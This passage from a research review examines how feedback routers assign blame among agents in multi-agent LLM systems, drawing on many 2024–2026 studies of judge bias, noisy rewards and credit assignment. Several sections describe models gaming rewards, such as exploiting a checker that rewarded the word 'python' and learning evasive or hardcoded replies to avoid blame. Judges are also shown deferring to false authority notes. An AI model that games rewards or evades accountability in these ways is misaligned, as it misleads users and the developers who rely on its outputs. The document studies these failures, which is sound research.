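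Before the router reads a complaint, a developer could remove the customer's diagnosis and keep the description of what went wrong. Arslan's one-clause test suggests the same trade-off here, since this would protect the planner from false accusations but also discard correct ones. The developer would therefore need to know how often customers' diagnoses are right.

### Position, self-preference and authority

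Researchers have found many biases in LLM judges, but mostly when the judges grade answers. The evidence on whether they also affect how judges assign blame varies by bias.

**Position.** *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges comparing two answers often favor one because of where it appears. Xu and Gao tested a related effect on blame, using 311 runs by an agent playing a text-based game, each with a planted error. In all but one, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error, so a model could find the error without understanding it. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

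GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 percentage points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Neither switched any of its correct answers to the new end of the reasoning, so they had not been relying on position as a clue. Four small models trained on the benchmark's answers had each scored at least 99.7 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points. Position can therefore influence which agent gets blamed, at least in models trained on runs where it gives away the answer. A developer who trains a router on planted errors should check that it still works without such clues.

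**Self-preference.** *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports that all four judges favored service agents from their own model family when grading how they handled complaints, though GPT-5 did so the least. Part of the effect may come from knowing or guessing who did the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style to recognize. Without labels, the preference disappeared. Scores rose when a set was labeled as the judge's own and fell when it was labeled as another's, even if the label was false.

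Both results concern grading. The closest evidence about blame is the role test by Li and colleagues, in which models were more lenient when told the failure was theirs. None of these studies tested whether a router is less likely to blame agents that run on the same model as the router. Removing model names from the trace before routing would be an easy precaution.

**Authority.** In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check whether another agent had completed a task. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. The note led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. Judges still reversed about one in ten after a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

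In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five task sets, a false note was more likely to make judges reject correct work than accept faulty work. That is a bad sign for routers, because a mistaken complaint also pushes them toward finding a fault.

These verdicts were pass or fail. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the kinds of error in a failed run, and it followed a note from an expert more than one from an earlier LLM judge. This task is closer to assigning blame than pass-or-fail grading is, but the model didn't have to say which agent was responsible. Arslan's experiment shows that a router can adopt another agent's accusation, but it didn't test whether an expert's name would make that accusation more persuasive.

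Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also made the judges discard helpful corrections. A router that gives expert notes less weight might also dismiss a correction from the employee who opened the document store and found the expired refund policy.

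## How routing errors change what each agent learns

Suppose the refund system has received 100 justified complaints, and an investigator has traced 50 to the retriever, 20 to the planner and 30 to the writer. A feedback router then sorts the same complaints without seeing the investigator's answers. These numbers and the rates in the routing matrix below are hypothetical. In the matrix, half of the complaints caused by the retriever go to the writer, as might happen if the router favored the agent whose output the customer saw.

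| Agent at fault | Number of faults | Share sent to retriever | Share sent to planner | Share sent to writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Planner | 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Writer | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If agent i causes fᵢ faults and the router sends a share Cᵢⱼ of them to agent j, then agent j receives

nⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ Cᵢⱼ

critiques on average. For the writer, that is 50 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.90 = 60, and only 27 of the 60 concern its own faults. The retriever caused half of the trouble but receives just 23.5 critiques.

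This writer-heavy router sends 57 of 100 cases to the right agent. A router that spread its errors evenly would have the same accuracy if it sent 57 percent of each agent's faults to that agent and 21.5 percent to each of the other two.

| Agent | Faults | Critiques from the writer-heavy router | Share deserved | Critiques from the even router | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 50 | 23.5 | 85% | 39.25 | 73% |
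| Planner | 20 | 16.5 | 61% | 28.6 | 40% |
| Writer | 30 | 60 | 45% | 32.15 | 53% |

Although the two routers are equally accurate, a developer who counted critiques would start with the writer under one router and the retriever under the other. Under the even router, most of the critiques the planner receives are about other agents' faults, because the planner causes the fewest faults.

### The break-even point

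Suppose a correct critique removes an amount a of an agent's error and a wrong one adds an amount b. If a share s of the agent's critiques are correct, its error changes on average by

(1 − s)b − sa

per critique. The agent improves only if this is negative, which requires s to be greater than b/(a + b).

If a wrong critique does as much harm as a correct one does good, the break-even share is one half, so the writer gets worse under the writer-heavy router and the planner gets worse under the even one. If a wrong critique does half as much harm, the break-even share is one third and every agent improves under both routers. If it does twice as much harm, the share is two thirds and only the retriever improves.

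When a and b are the same for every agent, the two routers produce the same total improvement, 57a − 43b. They differ in which agent gets worse, and this matters because the agents do different work. If the writer gets worse, it could spoil answers to questions that don't involve the refund policy.

### Random errors and errors an agent can exploit

The break-even calculation assumes that an agent learns only from the critiques it receives. Many training methods also use cases where the agent receives no penalty. They have a model write several answers to the same question, score them, and make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

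Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when such scores contain random errors. They summarize the scorer by a number called Youden's index:

J = (share of good answers it accepts) − (share of bad answers it accepts).

In their model, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is proportional to J. The model being trained therefore learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, and it too switched from improving to getting worse when J fell below zero.

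The writer-heavy router leaves the writer unblamed in 53 percent of the cases the writer didn't cause (37 of 70) and in 10 percent of the cases it did. The writer's J is therefore 0.43, and by this standard training would still improve the writer, although more than half of the critiques it receives should have gone to other agents. The router does less damage if the training method can learn from cases where an agent isn't blamed as well as from cases where it is.

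That reassuring result holds only if undeserved blame falls at random, which it wouldn't in the refund system. If the writer receives an expired page, it will draw a complaint by repeating "30 days" but may avoid one by answering "please check our website." A method that compares the two replies would favor the evasive one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.85 percent after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. But in another study, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" left a model with an accuracy of 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6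 percent under a correct checker. The model had found an easy way to be rewarded every time. Evasive replies could give a refund writer a similarly easy way to be rewarded, even if the router made few mistakes overall.

A developer could avoid choosing which agent to blame by giving all of them the same reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but the other agents' luck adds a lot of noise. Rewarding only the agent whose output the system selects is biased, because that agent learns to get selected at its competitors' expense. The result concerns rewards for selection, but a router that penalizes only the agent it names could give agents a similar incentive to avoid being named.

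### Evasion and workarounds

The easiest thing for a wrongly blamed writer to learn is to make fewer definite claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a related effect in a single model. Rewarding the model only for the share of its claims that were true raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. But its answers won only 43.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of its facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain in accuracy and raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. A writer penalized for a retriever's errors has even less chance of avoiding penalties by answering well than this model, which was penalized for its own errors.

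Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, studied a pair of roles much like the retriever and writer. A searcher collects documents and a generator answers from them. If both receive a reward only for a correct final answer, each loses reward when the other fails. The researchers instead let the generator decline to answer during training and rewarded the two roles separately:

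- The searcher earns a reward if the documents are sufficient and the generator chooses to answer, even if the answer is wrong.
- The generator earns a reward for a correct answer when the documents are sufficient, and for declining when they are not.

This creates a new risk that the generator will decline too often, since declining is easier than answering. The researchers countered it by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, so that the generator was trained to answer even when some of the evidence was irrelevant. Across seven question sets, their system answered 42.3 percent correctly with one underlying model and 47.2 percent with another, compared with 40.3 and 45.6 percent for the best alternatives.

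The gains are modest, and the method wouldn't fully protect the refund writer. The researchers counted documents as sufficient if they contained the known right answer. The expired page doesn't contain "14 days," so the writer would earn a reward for declining and nothing for repeating what the page says. But separate rewards help most when each agent can recognize bad input, and this writer can't tell when to decline because the expired page looks valid.

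A writer blamed for the retriever's fault might also learn to work around it. After enough corrections, its instructions could include the line "the return period is always 14 days." Complaints would stop even though the retriever still fetched the old page. If the shop later extended the period to 21 days and someone repaired the retriever, the writer would ignore the correct page and keep giving the period as 14 days.

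Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found signs of this kind of dependence in a customer-service system with four modules, which rewrite the customer's request, plan the work, choose a tool and compose a reply. They replaced each module's output with one from a stronger model and found that the tool-choosing module contributed most to failures. But when they added five worked corrections to that module's prompt, performance fell with two of the three underlying models and barely changed with the third. With all three models, performance was better when they added corrections to the request-rewriting module instead.

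Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the usual mistakes of the tool-choosing module, so changing its output disrupted them. Before the repair, they had found signs of such compensation in 98.2 and 96.0 percent of tasks for the two models that got worse, and in none for the third. Three models are too few to establish this explanation. Other repairs to the same module made no difference, and substituting the correct tool choice helped greatly in both models where they tried it, so part of the problem probably lay in how they wrote the corrections. Still, a developer can't assume that a critique helps because it reached the right agent, so *a* in the break-even formula can be negative.

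Retraining the later agents doesn't always solve this. Wu, Guo and colleagues showed in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) that improving one model in a system that detects cars and pedestrians could make a later model less accurate, even after they retrained the later model on the improved output. The later model may be too simple to use the better information, or may need more training examples than it has.

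### The loop of repeated blame

Misrouting also leaves the true fault in place. The retriever keeps fetching the expired page, new customers complain, and the router sends their complaints to the writer too.

To see how this could develop, take the hypothetical refund numbers and suppose that every fault leads to one complaint and the number of customers stays the same in each round. Suppose also that each correct critique lowers an agent's fault count in the next round by 0.5, and each wrong one raises it by 0.5.

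| Router | Complaints in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Writer's own faults in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 50 | 25 | 30, 15, 7.5 |
| Writer-heavy | 100 | 93 | 84 | 30, 33, 32 |
| Always blames the writer | 100 | 120 | 130 | 30, 50, 60 |

The writer-heavy router makes the writer slightly worse at first, but the retriever still receives enough of its own critiques to improve. As the retriever's faults become rarer, the writer receives fewer misrouted critiques, and the system slowly recovers. When the router sends every critique to the writer, the retriever and planner never change. Complaints rise toward a limit of 140, half of them about the writer's own faults. The router's accuracy rises from 30 to 46 percent by the third round because the writer has become worse, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the router was improving.

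Organizations can fall into a similar loop. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, drew on 64 interviews at a division of a US carmaker. They describe managers who blame lazy workers for low output when the real cause is a poor production process. Under pressure, workers produce more, partly by spending less time on maintenance and improvement. The managers see the higher output but not the neglected work, and conclude that the workers needed pressure. When the process later deteriorates, they blame the workers again. The refund developer could be misled in the same way, because a writer that has learned to avoid naming deadlines will cause fewer complaints about wrong ones, which seems to confirm that the writer was at fault.

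*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) documents such a loop in the training of individual models. The models solved problems by alternating between reasoning and calls to a software tool, and every step in an attempt received the same credit or penalty, based on the final answer. A tool call that worked was therefore penalized if the model later reasoned its way to a wrong answer. The researchers prove that, among several attempts at one problem, tool calls receive negative credit overall whenever the wrong attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than the right ones, even if most attempts succeed.

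Failed calls made this worse because the models tended to try again, which lengthened unsuccessful attempts and extended the penalty to the retries, including those that worked. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, its accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a reference model trained without tools. It used the tool about as often as before, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully. A revised method removed the negative overall credit, compared answers written with and without the tool, and had the model practice past successful calls. This raised average accuracy by 4.61 percentage points for one model and 3.61 for another. The experiments provide direct evidence that penalizing a working part for a later part's mistakes can damage the working part, though they involved neither complaints nor a router.

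### Recovering the true fault counts

A developer who knows the routing matrix can work backward from the critiques. With R, P and W for the numbers of faults by the retriever, planner and writer, the refund example gives three equations:

- 0.40R + 0.10P + 0.05W = 23.5
- 0.10R + 0.50P + 0.05W = 16.5
- 0.50R + 0.40P + 0.90W = 60

The only solution is R = 50, P = 20 and W = 30. In matrix notation, f = (Cᵀ)⁻¹n, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. The inverse exists if no agent's row is a weighted combination of the others, in which case each agent's faults leave a distinguishable pattern.

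A router that sends every critique to the writer leaves no such pattern. Each of its rows is (0, 0, 1), so the writer receives 100 critiques whether the retriever caused none of the faults or all of them. The single evaluator in the simulated trading firm came close to this by repeatedly naming the Fundamentals Analyst.

Even when the inverse exists, chance can distort the result. If five complaints went to the retriever instead of the writer, the counts would be 28.5, 16.5 and 55, and the same calculation would give about 65, 18 and 17 faults. The developer would still start with the retriever but badly underestimate the writer's share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting an LLM judge's pass rate is unstable in the same way when the judge's J is small.

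The developer also has to estimate the matrix of the router's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from cases with known answers, and a developer could do the same with complaints whose causes an investigator has confirmed. Planting faults would take less work, but models find planted faults more easily than natural ones, so the matrix would understate the router's errors. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates error rates from the unreliable labels alone, assuming that the rates depend only on the true category. Complaints probably violate that assumption, because "the limit is 14 days" is easier to trace than "the assistant lied," even when the same agent is at fault.

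Even a perfect matrix couldn't correct individual cases. Of the 60 complaints sent to the writer, 27 belong to the writer, 25 to the retriever and 8 to the planner, but the matrix doesn't show which are which. The writer is still the best single guess for each complaint, so a developer who relied on the matrix alone would leave all 60 with the writer. The same is true of the complaints sent to the other two agents.

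### Correcting the training signal

Training depends on averages over many cases, so error rates can help there. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied examples in two categories with some of the labels randomly reversed. They changed the penalty for each mistake so that the effects of wrong labels cancel on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the idea to rewards. If a fifth of all 0 and 1 rewards are reversed, their method replaces an observed 1 with 1.33 and an observed 0 with −0.33. A case that deserves 1 then receives, on average,

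0.8 × 1.33 + 0.2 × (−0.33) = 1,

and one that deserves 0 receives an average of 0.

The correction adds noise, so training needs more data. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², where e₊ and e₋ are the shares of high and low rewards that errors reverse. With 10 percent errors in each direction, this factor is about 1.6. With 45 percent, it is 100. At 50 percent, the reward carries no information and the correction would divide by zero.

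Corrections like these have worked in language-model training when the errors were random or came from a checker that rejected unfamiliar formats. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that estimates how often a checker wrongly rejects answers by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a second model. With format errors, the method raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 percent. But in another study, a correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the two main corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit, and the refund writer's evasive replies would be errors of that kind.

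Old verdicts can also mislead a new router trained on them. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that wrong labels leave the best possible classifier unchanged if, for every kind of case, the true label is still the most common one. The condition is exact when the evidence fully determines the answer. The even router meets this condition because it sends 57 percent of each agent's faults to that agent. With enough of its verdicts and complete traces, a new router could in principle learn to be right every time. The writer-heavy router doesn't meet the condition for the retriever's faults, because it sends 50 percent of them to the writer and 40 percent to the retriever. A new router that learned its most common verdicts would send all the retriever's faults to the writer and be 50 percent accurate overall, which is less accurate than the router it learned from.

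## Experiments that turn routed feedback into rewards

The break-even calculation used hypothetical values for the benefit of a correctly routed critique and the harm of a misrouted one. An experiment could measure both by deliberately sending some critiques to the wrong agent and observing what each agent learns. No published experiment appears to have done so. The closest is M3HF, in which a language model assigns a person's comments to agents and converts them into rewards.

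### A kitchen with three chefs

Wang and colleagues trained three simulated chefs to make salads in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The chefs fetch vegetables, chop them, put them on a plate and deliver it. Each chef sees only the area around it. The chefs are small neural networks that learn by trial and error, not language models. Like the refund agents, they share one result. A correct salad earns 200 points and each chopped vegetable earns 10.

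Training pauses after every 5,000 games so that a person can watch a video of the chefs and comment, at most five times in all. GPT-4o assigns each comment to one chef or to all of them. It then chooses a reward template, such as one for moving toward an object or for performing an action, and fills in the details.

In the paper's example, the person says that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. GPT-4o picks the distance template, which gives the red chef this reward at every step:

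reward = −√[(x of chef − x of onion)² + (y of chef − y of onion)²].

If the red chef stands three squares across and four squares down from the onion, the distance is 5 and the reward is −5. One step across shortens the distance to √20, or about 4.5, and raises the reward to about −4.5, so the chef learns to approach the onion.

Now suppose GPT-4o assigns the comment to the green chef. The green chef learns to approach the onion and may abandon the lettuce, while the red chef learns nothing new. In an open kitchen, the mistake might be harmless, because the green chef could fetch the onion just as well. But one of the three test kitchens has a partition that forces the chefs on either side to cooperate, so a chef on the wrong side might never reach the onion. The refund system is more like the divided kitchen, because the writer can't take over the retriever's search.

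GPT-4o could make a second mistake when it fills in the template. If the green chef's reward contains the red chef's position, the green chef gains and loses points for movements it mostly can't control.

### What the router sees

The assignment prompt contains the comment, the number of chefs and their colors, but not the video or a record of the game. GPT-4o therefore has to work out which chef the person means, and the person has already worked out which chef is at fault. It would have no basis for assigning a comment such as "someone keeps leaving the onion on the counter." The experiment is more like a supervisor correcting workers they can see than a customer complaining about a refund.

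Even this easier task could produce errors. The published prompt lists a green chef as agent 1, a rose chef as agent 2 and a blue chef as agent 3, but the reply format starts with agent 0. In the onion example, the red chef is agent 1. If the software used the numbers inconsistently, it could have sent comments to the wrong chef. Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often GPT-4o chose the right chef. Each training run had at most five comments, so the researchers could have checked every one by hand.

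### Keeping the rewards that seem to help

M3HF allows for some comments being wrong. Each chef learns from the weighted sum of a pool of rewards, which starts with the original task reward. A new reward enters the pool with a moderate weight, and the older ones lose some of theirs. If the score on the original task has risen after more training, the software raises the newest reward's weight by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it lowers the weight by the same amount, to a minimum of zero.

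Suppose older weights shrink by 10 percent for each newer reward and the fixed amount is 0.1. When the onion reward joins the task reward, the formula gives the onion reward a weight of 0.36 and the task reward 0.64. If the score then rises, the onion reward's weight becomes 0.46, and if the score falls, it becomes 0.26. The rule adjusts only the newest reward, so after the next comment the onion reward's weight just shrinks with age. Even if the onion reward had lowered the score, it would still make up about 21 percent of the total in the following round.

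Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method in the divided kitchen, with a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato. For each experiment, they did three training runs, each with a different random seed.

| Version | Average score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Comments turned directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| GPT-4o assigns and structures the comments | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| The same, with the weighting rule | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

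The first step adds 23.4 points, but this gain can't be attributed to routing alone, because the simplest version lacks both the assignment to chefs and the structured handling of comments. The weighting rule adds another 34.0 points, possibly because some of the new rewards were harmful and the rule weakened them. It isn't clear from the results whether any harmful rewards came from bad advice, bad formulas or misrouting.

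Each version had only three runs, but the gaps between versions are large compared with the variation between runs. The paper also gives a score of 164.8 for the full method on the same task after 400 rounds of training, but doesn't explain how this relates to the 102.7. The ranking of the three versions is therefore more reliable than the size of the gains.

To test poor feedback, the researchers told the chefs after a badly played game that they had succeeded and that there was "nothing to improve." The chefs ended up only slightly worse than chefs trained without comments. This shows that empty praise does little damage, but it doesn't test misrouting. The praise gave no chef anything to change, whereas a misrouted comment contains a definite instruction that the wrong chef could learn well.

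In another test, Gemini 1.5 Pro watched the videos and wrote the comments. It gave vague advice, such as "improve coordination," and the chefs benefited little. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably notice more. Vague advice would still be a problem for any router, since it doesn't point to a particular chef.

A small change to this experiment would test misrouting directly. The researchers could keep the same comments and swap the recipients of 0%, 20% or 50% of them. Comparing the scores would show how much harm misrouting does, and repeating the test without the weighting rule would show how much of that harm the rule prevents.

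### What the robustness guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee against bad comments. Apart from a small term for imperfect training, it reads:

final score − initial score ≥ (sum of the gains from helpful comments) − δ,

where δ is a limit on the damage that doesn't grow with the number of comments. The guarantee assumes that all rewards are bounded, that training finds nearly the best behavior for whatever reward a chef receives, and that the software measures changes in the task score accurately.

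The bad comments can include misrouted ones. For example, the green chef might get the onion comment meant for the red chef, collide with the red chef and lower the score from 100 to 80. The rule would reduce the weight of the mistaken reward, but it wouldn't pass the comment to the red chef, so the useful advice would be lost.

The weighting rule can also miss a harmful reward. All the chefs share one task score, so the rule has its own credit assignment problem. Suppose a correct comment and a misrouted one arrive in the same round. The correct one improves the red chef's work, which adds 30 points, and the misrouted one makes the green chef's work worse, which subtracts 10. The score rises by 20, so the rule gives both rewards more weight.

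A comment about something the score doesn't measure is harder still. If the person wants the red chef to carry the finished salad, the team earns 200 points whoever carries it, so sending the comment to the green chef may not lower the score. If the score stays the same, the rule reduces the reward's weight even when the comment went to the right chef. Whether the reward survives depends on what else happened in that round. The refund developer would have the same problem with a complaint about a rude reply if the task score counted only correct deadlines. The developer might not have a task score at all, since a complaint is often the first sign that an answer was wrong.

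The guarantee is weaker than it looks because its stated assumptions can count recoveries as gains. Suppose the score falls from 100 to 70 after a bad comment, recovers to 100 after a good one, then repeats the cycle. The assumptions compare consecutive rounds, so each recovery counts as a gain of 30. The formula then gives a minimum improvement of 60 − δ, but the actual improvement is zero. The bound therefore holds only if δ is at least 60, and more cycles would require a larger δ. The proof avoids this problem by measuring each gain from the previous successful round, so a recovery to the same score doesn't count.

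The limit δ is also very loose. In the experiments, each step's reward counted 1 percent less than the one before, so the formula for δ multiplies the effect of a bad reward by 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. For the first bad comment, the new reward has a weight of about one third, and a delivery can make two rewards differ by 200 points. The limit is therefore roughly 200 × 1/3 × 200, or more than 13,000 points, in a game where a perfect salad earns about 230. Because the limit is so loose, the experiments support the weighting rule better than the guarantee does.

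### Limiting what a wrong reward can do

The form of a reward affects how much damage it can do when it is wrong. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, trained single agents on the judgments of error-prone language models. A model saw pairs of consecutive situations in a game and ranked them by how close each was to the goal. A smaller network learned from these rankings to give every situation a score, σ. The agent's reward was the change in score from one step to the next:

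reward at step t = σ(situation at t) − σ(situation at t − 1).

This is a form of potential-based shaping, which limits harm in two ways. First, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. An agent that moves through situations with scores of 2, 5, 3 and 6 earns +3, −2 and +3, for a total of 4, the difference between the last score and the first. Moving back and forth between situations therefore earns nothing extra. If the agent received the scores themselves as rewards, it could stay in one overrated situation and collect points at every step.

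The onion reward in M3HF is the riskier kind, because a chef loses points at every step it spends away from the onion. If the green chef receives that reward by mistake and works five squares away for 100 steps, it loses 500 points before weighting, more than the 200 that a salad earns. A reward based on the change in distance would give it 5 points in total for walking to the onion and nothing for staying there. The same misrouted comment would then distract the green chef from the lettuce far less.

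The second protection concerns judgments that the model is unsure of. For one pair of situations taken alone, if the model prefers the first in a share p of its answers, training pushes the difference in scores toward

ln[p/(1 − p)].

The difference is 2.2 when 9 out of 10 answers are in favor, 0.4 when 6 are, and zero when 5 are. When the model's answers contradict each other, they therefore produce almost no reward, and the agent learns little from the pair instead of learning something false.

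This doesn't help with consistent errors. If the model picks the worse situation in 9 answers out of 10, the difference is still 2.2, but in the wrong direction. A developer could run the refund complaint through a router several times and weaken the reward if the answers varied, but this check would miss a router that blames the writer every time because the customer saw only the writer's reply.

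Lin and colleagues measured how often the models ranked situations correctly in a small maze. In the version with two locked doors, GPT-4 was right 99 percent of the time and Llama-3 8B 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In most of the maze tests, rewarding changes in the scores derived from these rankings worked better than rewarding the scores themselves. But with a single answer per pair from either of the two weakest models, agents didn't learn in either maze with locked doors, whichever kind of reward they received. Rewarding changes in score can't add information that the rankings lack. On a simulated hopping robot, rewarding the scores themselves worked better than rewarding changes when the rankings came from the weaker models. The researchers suspect that their instruction to compare the robot's speed guided these models poorly. Each test had only one agent, so none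 involved choosing which agent to reward.

### A language model that splits the team's reward

A language model can also divide a numerical reward among agents without any human comment. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) used Gemma-7B, a small open model, to do this. The model received a description of the task, definitions of common teamwork failures, and a record of what the agents saw, what they did and the rewards they received. It then wrote an explanation and a list of credits for each agent, with one credit per step. The agents learned from these credits and afterwards worked without the model.

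The researchers compared this method, LLM-MCA, with three established ways of training teams, using five training runs for each. In a second version, the model also suggested a task for each agent during training.

| Test | LLM-MCA | With suggested tasks | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering apples, average of seven settings | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Moving shelves in a warehouse, average of three settings | 13.34 | 24.12 | 1.83 |
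| Repairing a space telescope | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

These gains are large, especially in the warehouse, but they don't show that the model divided the credit correctly. The model also rewarded useful intermediate steps, while the warehouse itself rarely gives points. It could also read what the task was, while the established methods had to discover this by trial and error. A model that split every reward equally might have produced part of the improvement, but the researchers didn't test that.

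They also didn't compare the credits with the agents' true contributions, and a sample output gives some reason to doubt the credits. Over nine steps, the model gave an agent called Alice credits of 3, then seven 1s, then 5. It gave Bob the same credits except for a 2 at the first step. According to its explanation, Alice had contributed slightly more in the later stages, but her extra point was for the first step. A developer who read only the explanation would get a false idea of what Alice was learning.

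Other designs give the model less power over the reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, let agents rate themselves and one another but keep the task result as the main part of the reward. Their credit methods often improved how pairs of agents did on mathematics problems, though the gains varied with the model and the test. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model only chooses which part of a run to examine, and new continuations from that point determine the credit. If a feedback router worked this way, a wrong guess would waste some continuations but would be less likely to penalize an agent that wasn't at fault.

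### Estimated credit against exact credit

To find out how much errors in credit matter, researchers need a task where they know the right answer. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, built a game in which agents act in a fixed order, each sees the earlier actions, and all share one reward. Because they had written the rules and knew each agent's habits, they could calculate the exact credit:

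credit = (expected reward once the agent has acted) − (expected reward just before it acts).

For the refund retriever, this would be how much handing over a particular page changes the chance of a correct answer. It includes the page's effect on what the writer then does, unlike a difference reward that holds the other agents' actions fixed.

COSAC estimates this credit without a language model. It fits a formula to a batch of past runs that divides the reward into one part for each agent's action. It then samples likely actions for the later agents and uses the formula to predict the reward, so it doesn't need to score any new runs. The researchers compared it with giving every agent the same reward and with the replay method that Chen and colleagues describe in *The Trace Is the State*. The table shows the average squared error in the credit, as a multiple of COSAC's, and the shortfall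 from the best possible result during training.

| Method | Error in credit, 16 agents | Shortfall, 2 agents | Shortfall, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSAC | 1 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Replay | about 2 | 0.244 | 0.273 |
| Same reward for all | about 30 | 0.116 | 0.125 |

With two agents, the undivided reward worked slightly better than COSAC. With ten, COSAC reduced the shortfall by 18 percent, a modest gain given how much more accurately it assigned credit. Replay assigned credit fairly accurately but had the worst shortfall, because every method had the same budget for scoring runs and replay used most of it to measure credit. A developer who pays for each replay also has to choose between identifying the agent at fault more accurately and making more corrections.

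The undivided reward's errors are random and tend to average out, but systematic errors don't, as a second game with two agents shows. Each agent picks one of four numbers, and the team gains a point if the sum is even and loses one if it is odd, so no number is good or bad by itself. When COSAC gave each agent a separate part of the reward, the shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the undivided reward. Adding a term for each pair of numbers reduced the shortfall to 0.084.

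In this game, dividing the reward badly was worse than not dividing it. Case B in the refund example has a similar structure, since neither the retriever's correction nor the writer's helps alone. A router that always names one agent there could do more harm than one that sends the complaint to both. But when the reward in the same game was a simple sum of the agents' contributions, adding pair terms raised the shortfall from 0.160 to 0.183, because the formula had more terms to fit with the same data.

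Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of small language models. In one example, four agents took turns answering a science question whose correct answer was A, and each could read the earlier answers.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A | D | D | A |
| Signal from the undivided reward | −0.016 | −0.016 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Signal from COSAC | +0.040 | −0.109 | −0.109 | +0.138 |

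The undivided reward slightly discouraged all four answers, including the right ones, while COSAC encouraged only the right ones. Across ten questions, when the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC reduced the shortfall during training by 17 percent. When the reward was the share of agents that answered correctly, the undivided reward led to a higher final average score, 0.922 against 0.903.

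A coding team is closer to the refund system because its agents have different jobs. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked on short Python programs, and automatic tests scored only the final program. COSAC reduced the average shortfall by 61 percent, but one of the ten tasks, converting degrees to radians, accounted for most of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24 percent, and COSAC did better on three of the remaining nine tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. In 22 of the 30 pairs of training runs, both methods reached the same final score, so assigning credit more accurately mainly made learning faster.

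## Experiments that turn routed feedback into new instructions

A developer can also have a language model use routed feedback to rewrite an agent's prompt. Misrouting might do less damage here than with rewards. A chef in M3HF learns whatever its reward encourages, but a model that edits prompts may draw a sensible lesson even from criticism that doesn't fit. Some experiments suggest that the target of the feedback hardly matters, and others that it matters a great deal.

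### Wrong answers that did little harm

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a popular way of improving prompts. A model works out how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce a better answer, and then rewrites the prompt. The method is modeled on ordinary training, where a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a model's weights. If written feedback worked like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers would make the prompt worse.

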